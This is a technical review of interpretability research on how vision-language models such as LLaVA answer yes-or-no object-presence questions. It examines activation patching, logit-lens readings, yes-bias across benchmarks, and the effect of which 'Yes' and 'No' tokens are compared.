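Let δ be the difference between a head's outputs in the two runs, and let *d* now be the word vector for "blue" minus the one for "red". For a small δ, ignoring the final normalisation, swapping the head's output changes the logit difference by about

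$$d \cdot J\delta = d \cdot \delta + d \cdot (J - I)\,\delta$$

where *J* is the Jacobian from that point to the final residual stream and *I* is the identity matrix. A lens on the head's output reads only the first term, its direct contribution, whereas activation patching also includes the second, its influence through later heads and MLPs. A writing head has a large first term, while a routing head can have a first term of zero and a large second one.

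A routing signal may not resemble the answer. An instruction to use general knowledge is the same for a strawberry as for a banana, but the answers are "red" and "yellow". A head that passes on only the instruction writes nearly the same vector in both cases, so it cannot favour "red" for the strawberry and "yellow" for the banana. The correct colour appears only after a later component has used the instruction.

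A head with a near-zero lens result may not be a routing head. It might encode the colour in a form that a later MLP turns into a word. Or it might raise "blue" slightly more than "red" but raise 20 unrelated words even more, so that the top-20 test misses its direct effect. Path patching would help separate these cases, but Lietzow and colleagues patched only whole outputs. They also patched only the answer position, so their analysis leaves out heads that act at the image or question tokens, and their routing heads are early only relative to the writing heads.

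The score for the answer heads that Qian and colleagues adjusted on POPE also measures only direct contributions, so it can miss a head that controls the output of the heads writing "Yes" or "No". The colour experiment is further from a presence question, because the model is asked to ignore the picture and the answers are colours. A kitchen scene might make a model expect a microwave in a similar way, but no one has shown that the same heads would be responsible.

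### A head that responds to any object

In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) describe a head that seems to signal that an object is present. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to count objects in simple synthetic pictures, such as black dots on a white background, and decoded the outputs of individual heads into words. The output of head 8 in layer 26, close to the end of the model, decoded to "1" whenever any object was present, whatever the correct number. The outputs of some other late heads decoded to the number the model was about to give.

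This evidence is weaker than the patching results, because decoding the head's output does not show whether the model uses it. The decoding method, HeadLens, also relies on a tuned lens, whose constant term could favour "1" for every input. Che and colleagues' main test pictures contain one to ten objects, so a constant "1" would look the same as a signal that an object is present. Distinguishing the two requires pictures with no objects.

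Even if the head detects existence, it may not help answer a presence question. A photograph of a cat contains an object, but the answer to "Is there a dog in the image?" is still "No".

### Patching single heads on the presence question

*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* mainly asks models to list the objects in a picture, but its head-level patching experiment asks "Is there a [class] in the image?" The experiment uses 50 COCO photographs, each paired with a copy in which an image generator has replaced the object with background. The researchers patched every head in LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and InternVL3.5-8B, one at a time, by copying its activations at the prompt tokens from the run with the original photograph into the run with the edited copy.

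Most heads had an effect close to zero. The heads that mattered were mainly in layers 11 to 16 in the LLaVA models and layers 16 to 22 in InternVL. Some heads, especially in InternVL, made the correct answer less likely when patched in from the original photograph.

The researchers ran the same test on requests for an object's bounding box. The two tasks shared only two of their top ten heads in LLaVA and one in InternVL. Among the top 50, they shared between 15 and 20, compared with two or three expected by chance. The researchers describe the heads for the two tasks as largely distinct, but the two sets clearly overlap.

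The study concludes that a handful of heads account for nearly the whole effect, but its measure may exaggerate this. The study calculates the normalised effect using perplexity instead of the logit difference. For a one-token answer, perplexity is one divided by the answer's probability.

Suppose that "Yes" has a probability of 0.9 with the original photograph and 0.1 with the edited one, and that patching one head raises it from 0.1 to 0.2. Perplexity falls from 10 to 5, which closes 56% of the gap, even though the model still answers "No". If "Yes" and "No" are the only two answers, the same patch closes only 18% of the gap in logit difference ("Yes" minus "No").

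The edited pictures cause a related problem, because the models still answered "Yes" to this question in 56% to 70% of cases across the edited set, even though the object had been removed. If the same is true of the 50 photographs, the models answer "Yes" in both runs for many pairs, with only a small gap in perplexity, which makes the normalised effect unstable. The researchers reply that pairing each photograph with its edited copy ensures that changes in perplexity reflect causal effects. That argument supports the direction of an effect more than its size.

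They also removed the top heads for the presence question, but measured the effect on bounding boxes. Bounding-box accuracy fell sharply, and they conclude that the model identifies an object before locating it. The experiment does not show whether the model needs the same heads to answer "Yes" or "No". The patching also does not separate heads that carry information about the object from heads that carry the answer, because removing the dog changes both.

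No study appears to have applied path patching, which limits a patch's effect to chosen paths, to the heads that answer "Is there a dog in the image?" Gandikota and colleagues used a similar method, patching queries, keys and values separately, but on the letter-in-a-shape task. For the presence question, studies have measured only the effects of whole head outputs, so it is unknown which heads in LLaVA's layers 11 to 16 write "Yes" directly and which act through later heads.

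## The yes-or-no answer forming at the last position

A head that pushes the model towards "Yes" or "No" must eventually change the logit difference at the answer position. The logit lens can track this difference from layer to layer. *Reading and editing the visual workspace of a vision-language model*, posted on the forum LessWrong in July 2026, does this for LLaVA-1.5-7B and compares the results with readings from the image tokens. Its author concludes that the model registers an object's absence but answers "Yes" anyway.

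### A lamp that is not in the picture

The model answered yes to "Is there a lamp in this image? Answer yes or no." for all 39 photographs without a lamp. It also answered yes all 39 times when the lamp was there, so its answer did not depend on whether a lamp was present.

The author then looked up object words at the image tokens with the Jacobian lens, which reads a vector by its average effect on later layers, and with the plain logit lens. These are the median ranks among the 32,000 vocabulary entries, where 1 is the strongest:

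| Object word | Jacobian lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| In the picture | 16 | about 11 |
| Absent, named in the question | 111 | 282 |
| Absent, not named in the question | 430 | 3,142 |

Both lenses rank present objects well above absent ones, so the result does not depend on the newer lens. Naming an absent object made its word easier to read at the image tokens, which was possible only because the question came before the image.

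At the answer position, the curve is flat in the early layers, starts to rise around layer 13, peaks around layer 20 and is still positive at the output. It looks almost the same for present and absent objects. The rise therefore shows the model forming a reply that it gives regardless of what the picture contains, and cannot come mainly from detecting the object.

The author also asked the model to choose between two objects, for example "Which of these is in the image: a lamp or a dog?", with the options in both orders. By exact match, the model was right in 38 of 39 trials with one order and 37 of 39 with the other. In two of the three misses, it answered "Dalmatian" for a dog. In the third, it called a phone a car, which suggests that the absent object was not always a lamp.

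### Whether the model ignores the evidence

The order of the prompt is a simpler explanation for the 39 wrong answers than the author's, which is that the yes-or-no format makes the model answer "Yes" by default even though the evidence is available all along. Abhinandan and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 answers "Yes" to every POPE question when the question comes before the image. When the image comes first, it usually gets more than 80% of them right, so it does use visual evidence to answer yes-or-no questions.

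Order can't be the whole explanation, because the two-option question also came before the image and the model answered it well. The two formats also require different comparisons. Suppose that in the yes-or-no format, the prompt adds 5 to the logit difference ("Yes" minus "No"), and the evidence adds 1 if the object is present and subtracts 1 if it is absent. The difference is then 6 or 4, so the model always answers "Yes". With two options, the model only needs more evidence for the dog than for the lamp, so a preference for "Yes" has no effect.

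In this example, the model uses the evidence, but the evidence is too weak to change the answer. The author similarly describes the signal as swamped by the bias. If the model ignored the evidence, the curves for present and absent objects would differ only by chance, whereas if the bias outweighed it, the curve for present objects would end slightly higher in most pictures. "Almost the same" is compatible with both explanations, so distinguishing between them requires comparing the final values picture by picture.

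The model may also have answered the two-option question by naming the most prominent object in the picture, without comparing the options. The answer "Dalmatian", which was not one of the options, suggests that it sometimes did this.

A gap between median ranks also doesn't show that the lens could correct individual answers, because the ranks for present and absent objects may overlap. Internal confidence, a score based on the same kind of reading, separated real from hallucinated objects in LLaVA's captions only moderately well. The lamp study may also be an easier test, because its published examples have one or two obvious subjects, such as a Dalmatian on grass.

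This is one author's informal study of one model. The author tested 13 kinds of object and wrote the code partly with AI. Repeating the study with the image first would show whether the constant "yes" still appears.

### How the yes-bias varies between benchmarks

*HallusionBench* (2023) measures yes-bias as the share of questions that the model answers with "Yes" minus the share for which "Yes" is correct:

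$$d_y = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbb{1}[\text{answer}_k = \text{Yes}] - \mathbb{1}[\text{truth}_k = \text{Yes}]\Big)$$

A model that always outputs "Yes" scores 0.5 on a balanced set. A score of 0 means that false "Yes" and false "No" answers are equally common, though both may be frequent.

Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, compared the two shares for LLaVA-1.5-7B on seven benchmarks:

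| Benchmark | "Yes" is correct | Model says "Yes" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 50.0% | 53.2% | 86.9% |
| BEAF (objects edited out of photographs) | 34.1% | 44.7% | 83.7% |
| MME (mostly knowledge about pictures) | 50.0% | 42.3% | 79.0% |
| NaturalBench (one caption, two similar pictures) | 50.0% | 85.7% | 60.2% |
| SugarCrepe (one picture, two similar captions) | 50.0% | 92.0% | 57.5% |
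| Winoground (captions that differ only in word order) | 50.0% | 95.4% | 53.4% |
| HallusionBench (illusions, text, reasoning) | 42.2% | 89.8% | 45.6% |

The bias is strong where the model does little better than guessing and weak where it can usually tell the answer. It also appears in models other than LLaVA. *VaPR* (2025) reports that Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL favour "Yes" on NaturalBench.

On POPE, even the direction of the bias depends on the set-up. In Chan and colleagues' test, the model answered "Yes" to 57.9% of the adversarial questions. In *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (Jayakumar and Thilak, 2026), the same model with its weights compressed to 4 bits answered "Yes" to only 45.2%. The accuracies were nearly equal, at 82.2% and 83.1%.

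Jayakumar and Thilak also measured how decisive the answers were. The average gap between the "Yes" and "No" logits was 2.07 for correct "Yes" answers and 1.48 for correct "No" answers, but only 0.70 for false "Yes" answers and 0.96 for false "No" answers. A gap of 0.70 makes "Yes" about twice as probable as "No", so false "Yes" answers in this set-up are usually close calls rather than cases where a strong bias overrides clear evidence.

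In layers 14 to 20, 8.0% of the last position's attention went to the image when the answer was wrong and 7.4% when it was right, so the wrong answers did not come from too little attention to the image either.

The last eight of LLaVA's 32 layers come after the peak in the lamp curves, but they can still change the reply. Chan and colleagues looked for a cause of the bias in these layers. Models like LLaVA give much of their attention to the tokens before the image, namely the start marker and the system message. In the last eight layers, the researchers moved all of this attention to the image and the question, in proportion to what each already received. The share of "Yes" answers fell from 95.4% to 75.4% on Winoground and from 89.8% to 59.6% on HallusionBench, and accuracy rose by 4.5 and 7.7 points, respectively.

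Accuracy on HallusionBench was higher when the attention was given only to the question (58.0%) than when it was given only to the image (51.5%). This counts against the idea that the bias comes simply from too little attention to the image. Chan and colleagues suggest that attention to the early tokens makes the model rely on coarse summaries of its input.

However, a general shift towards "No" could explain much of the improvement. The intervention reduced "Yes" answers on every benchmark, including MME, where the model already answered "Yes" too rarely and accuracy fell from 79.0% to 72.8%. On POPE, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.1% on the adversarial split but fell from 90.4% to 88.7% on the random one. To test whether redirecting the attention does more than shift answers towards "No", one could instead subtract a constant from every logit difference, chosen to give the same share of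 "Yes" answers as the intervention.

### Evidence that is encoded but does not decide the answer

Several more systematic studies support a weaker version of the lamp author's claim. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *MLLM can see?*, come closest to testing a presence question. They gave the model a picture and the unfinished reply "The image contains", followed by an object's name. For each of the 32 layers, they trained a classifier to tell from the vector at the last position whether the object was in the picture. The best classifier was right about 80% of the time for absent objects, and accuracy was higher in earlier layers than in the final ones.

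That position comes after both the picture and the object's name, so the classifier could be detecting a match between them. But its 80% is no better than LLaVA-1.5-7B's own score on POPE questions. The result may show that the model omits information from captions that it would use if asked directly, which is different from failing to use that information when asked whether an object is present.

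Wang and colleagues also tracked LLaVA-1.5-7B's next-word probabilities at points where a caption was about to name an absent object. Correct words were often more probable than the hallucinated word in layers 20 to 28, but less probable in later layers. The hallucinated word was still among the likely candidates in 91% of cases when the model was given no picture, so they attribute the hallucinations to the language model's priors. But a caption can continue correctly in many ways, so a higher probability for "umbrella" than for "bird" in the earlier layers doesn't mean that the model has evidence that no bird is present.

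Adding the scores from one of these intermediate layers to the final scores raised LLaVA-1.5's F1 on POPE from 82.2 to 86.7, which suggests that the late layers lose some useful information even on presence questions. F1 also depends on how often the model answers "Yes", so part of the gain could come from a change in bias.

Veikherman and colleagues estimated how many errors occur despite sufficient evidence. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects, placing the image before the question. A classifier based on readings from all layers detected evidence for the correct answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

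To allow for false detections, they added noise to the object and measured how often the classifier then failed to find the evidence. This gives a lower bound on the share of errors with encoded evidence:

$$\mu \ge 1 - \frac{P(\text{not detected} \mid \text{error})}{P(\text{not detected after noise} \mid \text{error})}$$

The bound is 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. It assumes that the classifier rejects evidence that is really missing at least as often as it rejects noisy evidence. That assumption could fail if, for example, "wood" scored highly for every table because tables are usually wooden.

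Strengthening attention to the object corrected 25.2% of the errors with detected evidence and 12% of the others. The difference supports their interpretation, although most errors remained in both groups. The questions also listed possible answers, one of which was always right, so they were more like "a lamp or a dog?" than "Is there a lamp?" *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) reports a similar gap for diagrams. A linear classifier could read the diagrams' details from LLaVA-1.5-7B's image tokens, even though the model's answers were wrong.

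Patching tests more directly whether the model uses the information a classifier can read. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) used 197 pairs of pictures, such as a normal ostrich and one edited to have three legs. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of the normal pictures but only 6 of the edited ones. In about half the cases where the model gave the usual number, a classifier identified the true number from an intermediate layer at the last position.

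They then copied the state at that position from the edited picture's run into the normal picture's run, one layer at a time, and measured the logit of the edited count minus the logit of the usual count. Copying states from the middle layers hardly changed this difference. The average effect jumped from 0.07 at the input of layer 27 to 0.23 after that layer's attention, and reached 0.30 at the output. The count that was readable in the middle layers therefore had little influence on the answer.

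Attention brings information from other positions to the last one, so patching after layer 27's attention step includes whatever that step has just brought in from the edited picture. The count that affected the answer may have been at the image or question tokens until then, so the jump does not show that layer 27 began to use information already at the last position.

Zhou and colleagues also blurred the pictures in RePOPE, the corrected version of POPE, until no outlines remained. About half of the answers never changed, and more than 90% of these were correct. They take this as a sign that models can score well without using visual detail. But a correct "No" about an absent object should stay the same after blurring, and "No" is the correct answer to more than half of the questions in RePOPE's random split.

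### Which "Yes" and which "No"

Any measurement of "Yes" minus "No" depends on which vocabulary entries are compared. LLaVA-1.5 has four entries for "Yes" (capitalised or lowercase, with or without a leading space) and four matching entries for "No". The prompt ends with "ASSISTANT:", so the answer starts a new word and takes a leading space. Jayakumar and Thilak found that, on 9,000 POPE questions, the model produced only the capitalised entries with a leading space, "Yes" 3,893 times and "No" 5,107 times.

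They compared two ways of reading the same predictions. The first uses only the scores for "yes" and "no" in lower case without a leading space, which the model never produced. The second compares the highest of the four "Yes" scores with the highest of the four "No" scores, and its result matches the word the model generates except in exact ties.

| POPE split | F1, lower-case pair | F1, all eight entries | Read as "Yes", lower-case pair | Read as "Yes", all eight |
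|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.840 | 0.871 | 64.4% | 41.1% |
| Popular | 0.796 | 0.850 | 70.7% | 43.4% |
| Adversarial | 0.761 | 0.822 | 76.0% | 45.2% |

Reading the answer from the lower-case pair makes the model look strongly biased towards "Yes", when it actually says "Yes" slightly too rarely. On the adversarial split, this turned 924 of the 1,644 "No" answers into "Yes" but left every "Yes" unchanged. It reversed 81% of the "No" answers about present objects and 50% of those about absent ones, so the unused lower-case entries probably still carry some of the model's evidence. Jayakumar and Thilak saved only which of the two scores was higher, so the size of the difference is unknown.

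They repeated the comparison on four more models. The table gives F1 on the adversarial split:

| Model | LLaVA-1.5's lower-case pair | LLaVA-1.5's eight entries | The model's own entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.761 | 0.822 | 0.822 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 0.667 | 0.000 | 0.852 |
| InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B | 0.707 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| mPLUG-Owl2-LLaMA2-7B | 0.775 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.667 | 0.000 | 0.846 |

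LLaVA-1.6-Mistral and Qwen2-VL use different vocabulary numbering from LLaVA-1.5, so LLaVA-1.5's entry numbers point to unrelated words in those models. Searching the generated text for "yes" or "no" gave the same F1 as using each model's own entries, except for InstructBLIP, where F1 fell to 0.667. InstructBLIP's decoded text did not begin with the answer.

It is unclear how many published results this affects. None of the six papers that Jayakumar and Thilak surveyed states which entries it compared. The papers' adversarial baselines for LLaVA-1.5-7B range from 73.5 to 82.1, but differences in prompts or numerical precision could also explain the spread. The audit's main run used 4-bit weights, so the size of the shift may differ at full precision.

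### How the choice changes a lens curve or a patching score

The same choice affects intermediate layers, where no generated word is available as a check. In this made-up example, the picture has no lamp and the model correctly answers "No". The lens gives these scores at the answer position:

| After layer | "Yes" with space | "No" with space | "yes" without space | "no" without space | Difference, with space | Difference, without space |
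|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | +2 |
| 20 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 3 | +1 | +3 |
| 32 | 18 | 20 | 11 | 10 | −2 | +1 |

With the pair of entries that the model uses, the curve starts at zero, moves slightly towards "Yes" and ends at "No". With the other pair, the model seems to favour "Yes" from layer 10 onwards and to end with a hallucinated answer.

Comparing the highest-scoring spelling of "yes" with the highest-scoring spelling of "no" gives the right answer after layer 32. After layer 10, however, those spellings are "yes" without a space (3) and "No" with a space (2), so the difference of 1 also includes a preference between spellings.

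Now suppose that a researcher restores one head's output from a clean run in which the picture does contain a lamp:

| | Difference, with space | Difference, without space |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run, lamp present | +4 | +5 |
| Corrupted run, lamp absent | −2 | +1 |
| Corrupted run, head restored | +1 | +4 |
| Normalised effect | 3/6 = 0.50 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

The head raises both differences by 3, but its normalised effect is 1.5 times as large with the second pair because that pair's clean and corrupted runs are closer together. The model also appears to answer "Yes" in both runs of the second pair, so a researcher who keeps only pairs of pictures with different answers would discard it.

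Direct logit attribution has the same problem, because each pair of entries defines its own direction *d*. A head may push towards "Yes" along one direction and towards "No" along another. Taking the highest of several scores does not solve this, since the direction changes whenever a different spelling scores highest.

For tracing, it is safest to compare the two entries that the model produces with the exact prompt, and to use the same pair for every layer and run. The lamp post doesn't specify which entries its curve compares. This doesn't affect the 39 "yes" answers, which the model generated itself, but with another pair the curve might start rising at a layer other than 13 or peak at a layer other than 20.

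## Patching every layer in five models on object-presence questions

Patching whole sublayers (all of a layer's attention heads together, or its MLP) takes far fewer runs than patching single heads, so researchers can cover every layer of several models. Two studies have done this for object-presence questions, both corrupting the image with noise.

### Restoring sublayers at different positions

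In *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) asked LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat about objects that were present in 500 COCO photographs. They added noise to the whole photograph, which lowered the probability of "Yes", and then patched in states from the clean run. Each patch covered one layer and one kind of position, such as the image tokens over the object, the object's name in the question, or the answer position.

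| Restored state | Where it had a strong effect |
|---|---|
| Attention output | Answer position, in middle layers |
| MLP output | Image tokens over the object in early layers, the object's name in middle layers, the answer position in late layers |
| Whole residual stream | Image tokens in layers 0–10, the answer position in layers 18–31 |

The last row partly follows from the architecture, since the information starts in the image tokens and must reach the answer position. The timing is more informative, with most of the transfer happening between layers 10 and 18. The answer position's attention to the object and its name rises sharply around layer 15. Head-level patching of LLaVA on the presence question pointed to similar layers, 11 to 16.

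The effect at the object's name suggests that a model can answer a presence question through the text-mediated pathway. Restoring the MLP output there brings back some of the "Yes", so the word's representation must contain image information that later layers can use. But the photograph is still noisy in this run, so the pathway could be a fallback like the one Salazar and colleagues found in Qwen3-VL.

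Every correct answer here is "Yes", so a restored state might also raise the probability of "Yes" only by indicating that the picture is clear. Questions about absent objects would test this.

Li and colleagues then tried to strengthen the middle layers. At the answer position, they added the outputs of the three attention sublayers and three MLPs with the largest effects to the outputs of later layers. LLaVA's accuracy on the adversarial split of POPE rose from 79.0% to 85.2%. Judging by the F1 scores, correct "Yes" answers rose from about 1,090 to 1,185 and false ones fell from about 225 to 130, so the model improved on both present and absent objects. Accuracy was 78.5% when they restricted the method to the first ten layers and 80.4% when they restricted it to the last ten. Chan and colleagues measured a higher starting accuracy, 82.2%, with the same model, so the gain might be smaller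 in their set-up.

### Sorting sublayers into two groups

In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared correct and wrong answers in five models. For each model, they took 1,000 questions from POPE's adversarial split and added noise to the image tokens, with a spread three times that of the tokens. This reduced accuracy to about 50%. They then restored each attention sublayer and MLP in turn and measured the indirect effect on the correct answer's logit minus the incorrect answer's.

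To sort the sublayers, they normalised each effect and compared its average on correct and wrong answers:

$$d = \frac{\bar{e}_{\mathrm{correct}} - \bar{e}_{\mathrm{wrong}}}{s}$$

Here *e* is the normalised effect and *s* is its standard deviation within the two sets of answers. A sublayer counts if *d* is above 0.3 or below −0.3 and the difference remains significant after a correction for testing many sublayers. Liu and colleagues assign sublayers with a positive *d* to a "visual grounding pathway" and those with a negative *d* to a "hallucination pathway". Each pathway is a group of sublayers, and the experiment does not trace any path between them.

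The depths below are those of the three strongest sublayers in each group, from 0% for the first layer to 100% for the last:

| Model | Sublayers tested | Grounding group | Hallucination group | Depths, grounding | Depths, hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 72 | 14 | 12 | 0, 66, 94% | 97, 100, 91% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 64 | 18 | 30 | 65, 58, 55% | 23, 100, 39% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 80 | 11 | 20 | 8, 31, 3% | 41, 18, 49% |
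| InternVL3-8B | 56 | 21 | 6 | 81, 74, 70% | 100, 33, 0% |
| InternVL3-14B | 96 | 29 | 16 | 74, 68, 0% | 4, 9, 32% |

The groups contain 26 to 48 sublayers in total, and in LLaVA they make up three quarters of the model. The threshold of *d* = 0.3 is fairly low, since two bell-shaped distributions of equal width still overlap by about 88% at that value.

Liu and colleagues report that grounding sublayers concentrate in middle to late layers and hallucination sublayers in early layers and at both ends of the network. The strongest sublayers fit this pattern only loosely. Llama's top three grounding sublayers are all in the first third of the network, and Qwen's top three hallucination sublayers are all in the last tenth.

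The statistical evidence for a shared organisation is that no comparison between pairs of models found a significant difference in how the two groups are distributed over depth. With so few sublayers, these tests can easily miss a real difference. For example, if 9 of 12 sublayers were early in one model and 9 of 20 in another, Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of about 0.15.

A finer comparison counts against the claim. Liu and colleagues correlated the values of *d* at matching depths for six pairs of models. The 95% confidence interval excludes zero in four pairs, and the correlation is negative in three of those, reaching −0.33 for InternVL3-8B and Llama. In those three pairs, depths that favour the grounding group in one model tend somewhat to favour the hallucination group in the other.

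### Why LLaVA has two hallucination rates

Liu and colleagues give LLaVA's hallucination rate as 13.4% on the patching questions but 5.0% in a later test on 400 other questions from the same split. Their description of the patching experiment mentions only absent objects, where every wrong answer is a false "Yes". The figures suggest that the patching set also included present objects and that the 13.4% counts all wrong answers:

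| Model | "Hallucination rate", patching questions | All wrong answers, later test | False "Yes" when the object is absent, later test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 13.1% | 11.8% | 8.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 13.4% | 11.5% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 15.9% | 15.2% | 18.4% |
| InternVL3-8B | 12.6% | 11.6% | 15.6% |
| InternVL3-14B | 13.4% | 12.0% | 15.5% |

In every model, the patching rate is within two points of the overall error rate, while the rate of false "Yes" answers varies much more. The audit by Jayakumar and Thilak shows that reading "Yes" and "No" differently in the two experiments could also change the rate, but then the match in all five models would have to be a coincidence.

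If the 13.4% includes all errors, most of the LLaVA answers sorted as "hallucinated" are misses, meaning "No" answers about objects that are present. In the later test, 36 of LLaVA's 46 wrong answers were misses and 10 were hallucinations (false "Yes" answers). At the same ratio, about 29 of the 134 wrong answers in the patching set would be hallucinations.

The balance between false "Yes" answers and misses also depends on the set-up. Neuhaus and Hein ran the same version of LLaVA on the full adversarial split and counted 258 false "Yes" answers, or 17.2% of the questions about absent objects, and 165 misses. With their corrected labels, the misses fell to about 60 per split. Some of the errors that Liu and colleagues analysed may therefore be reasonable answers to mislabelled questions.

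Such labels can distort comparisons of right and wrong answers. *SpecLook* tested a score meant to separate a system's correct POPE answers from its wrong ones. Correcting the labels raised the score's AUROC from 80.5% to 89.6%.

### The sign reversal on wrong answers

In a second experiment with 400 questions per model, Liu and colleagues examined the indirect effects without normalising them. In all five models, restoring a grounding sublayer raised the correct answer when the model had been right, by 0.13 to 1.59 logits on average, but lowered it when the model had been wrong, by 0.07 to 1.08. They infer that during a hallucination the grounding sublayers have come to represent the wrong answer, and that the visual evidence is neither missing nor weak.

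The measure could produce this reversal without any such change. Restoring a clean state moves the corrupted run towards the model's own clean answer, whether or not that answer is correct. In this made-up case, the object is absent and the logit difference is "No" minus "Yes":

| | Clean answer "No" (correct) | Clean answer "Yes" (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run | +3 | −1 |
| Corrupted run | 0 | 0 |
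| One sublayer restored | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Indirect effect | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Normalised effect | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The sublayer restores half of the clean difference in both columns, but its indirect effect changes sign because the clean difference does. Normalising removes the reversal. Whether the sign reverses also depends on the model's answer under noise. If noise alone gave a difference of −2, partly restoring the wrong clean answer would raise the difference towards −1, and the indirect effect would be positive.

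The sorting rule makes a reversal even more likely. A sublayer enters the grounding group because its effect is larger on correct answers than on wrong ones, so a similar difference in a new sample of questions would partly reflect how the group was chosen. The rule uses normalised effects, so it doesn't guarantee that the plain effects will be negative on wrong answers.

The hallucination group's effects do not match its name. When the models answered correctly, restoring these sublayers lowered the correct answer's lead slightly in all five, by 0.01 to 0.53 logits. When they answered wrongly, it favoured the correct answer in four models, by 0.01 to 0.22 logits, and the wrong answer in InternVL3-8B. A simpler description is that the grounding group tends to push towards whatever answer the model finally gives, and the hallucination group tends to push slightly against it.

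### Redundancy or cancellation

Liu and colleagues also restored all the sublayers of a group together. If several sublayers carry the same evidence, the joint effect should be smaller than the sum of the separate effects. They measured this with the ratio

$$R = \frac{|\mathrm{IE}(\text{whole group})|}{\sum_i |\mathrm{IE}(C_i)|}$$

where *C_i* is one sublayer of the group. Across five models, two groups, and correct and wrong answers, *R* ranged from 0.07 to 0.69 and averaged 0.32. They interpret this as strong redundancy.

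But *R* is also low when sublayers push in opposite directions. Suppose four sublayers have effects of +2, +1, −1 and −1, and these add up. The joint effect is 1 and the magnitudes of the separate effects sum to 5, so *R* is 0.2 without any redundancy. The real groups also contain both positive and negative effects. On correct answers, between 61% and 83% of the separate effects in the grounding group were positive, and the rest were negative.

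A rough calculation suggests that cancellation between positive and negative effects could explain the average *R*. If a share *f* of the effects is positive, and all effects have the same size and add without interacting, *R* equals |2*f* − 1|. Applying this formula to the 20 reported shares gives an average of 0.33, almost exactly the measured value. Individual cases differ more. For Qwen's grounding group on correct answers, the formula gives 0.66 but the measured value is 0.37, which may reflect real redundancy or effects of unequal size. Comparing the joint effect with the signed sum of the separate effects would remove the cancellation from the measure.

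### The logit-lens check

As a check that did not use patching, Liu and colleagues applied the logit lens at the answer position for 200 questions per model and measured how much each layer changed the logit difference between the correct and incorrect answers. In four of the five models, layers assigned to the grounding group raised this difference by 0.31 to 1.62 per layer when the model answered correctly and lowered it by 0.22 to 0.79 when the model answered incorrectly. Layers in the hallucination group differed significantly from the grounding layers in both cases.

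In Llama, unlike the other four models, the grounding layers lowered the difference on correct answers and raised it on wrong ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that Llama's separate cross-attention layers make the logit lens unsuitable for it.

Part of the agreement in the other four models follows from dividing the answers into right and wrong ones. The starting value plus the changes over all layers must give a positive final difference when the model is right and a negative one when it is wrong, so some layers have to reverse direction between the two sets. The lens also cannot test the sublayers separately, because it was applied only once per layer. LLaVA has 48 selected sublayers in 32 layers, so at least half of its layers contain two of them.

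The lens readings also support the simpler description of the hallucination group. When the models answered wrongly, this group's layers moved the reading towards the correct answer in all five models, by 0.05 to 0.46 per layer.

### Suppressing the hallucination group

Liu and colleagues next scaled down the outputs of the hallucination group while each model answered, to a quarter of their original size in Qwen and to half in the other models. For LLaVA they scaled only the ten strongest sublayers, because scaling all 30 reduced accuracy by 9 points. They report that hallucination fell by between 40% and 76%, and accuracy by at most 2 points.

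The counts below are calculated from their percentages, on the assumption that half the questions concern absent objects, as in POPE:

| Model | Questions | False "Yes" answers | Misses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 500 | 21 → 10 | 38 → 54 | 88.2 → 87.2% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 400 | 10 → 6 | 36 → 40 | 88.5 → 88.5% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 500 | 46 → 11 | 30 → 66 | 84.8 → 84.6% |
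| InternVL3-8B | 500 | 39 → 14 | 19 → 54 | 88.4 → 86.4% |
| InternVL3-14B | 400 | 31 → 18 | 17 → 31 | 88.0 → 87.8% |

In every model, misses ("No" answers when the object was present) rose by at least as much as false "Yes" answers fell. Across all five models, there were 88 fewer false "Yes" answers and 105 more misses. The models answered "No" more often but did not become better at telling present objects from absent ones. LLaVA's 40% reduction in false "Yes" answers amounts to four questions. Scaling only its three or five strongest hallucination sublayers increased false "Yes" answers from 10 to 13.

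The test was supposed to use 400 questions that were not used for tuning, but the reported baselines for Qwen, Llama and InternVL3-8B match those 400 combined with the 100 tuning questions. Qwen's 8.4%, for example, is 21 of 250 absent objects, made up of 6 of 50 in the tuning set and 15 of 200 in the test set. This discrepancy probably matters less than the rise in misses, since the tuning chose only a scaling factor and, for LLaVA, the number of sublayers.

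A fixed shift towards "No" might have the same effect as the suppression. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) tested a fixed shift as a control for contrastive decoding, which adjusts the model's scores by comparing them with those for a distorted input. Adding 0.84 to every "Yes" minus "No" score difference gave LLaVA-1.5-7B an accuracy of 86.9% on POPE, compared with 85.9% for the best contrastive method and 85.5% for the unmodified model. The shift was towards "Yes" because the unmodified model answers "No" too often. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) obtained gains similar to those of contrastive decoding by pushing all answers towards "Yes", either with extra text in the prompt or with a change to the output scores.

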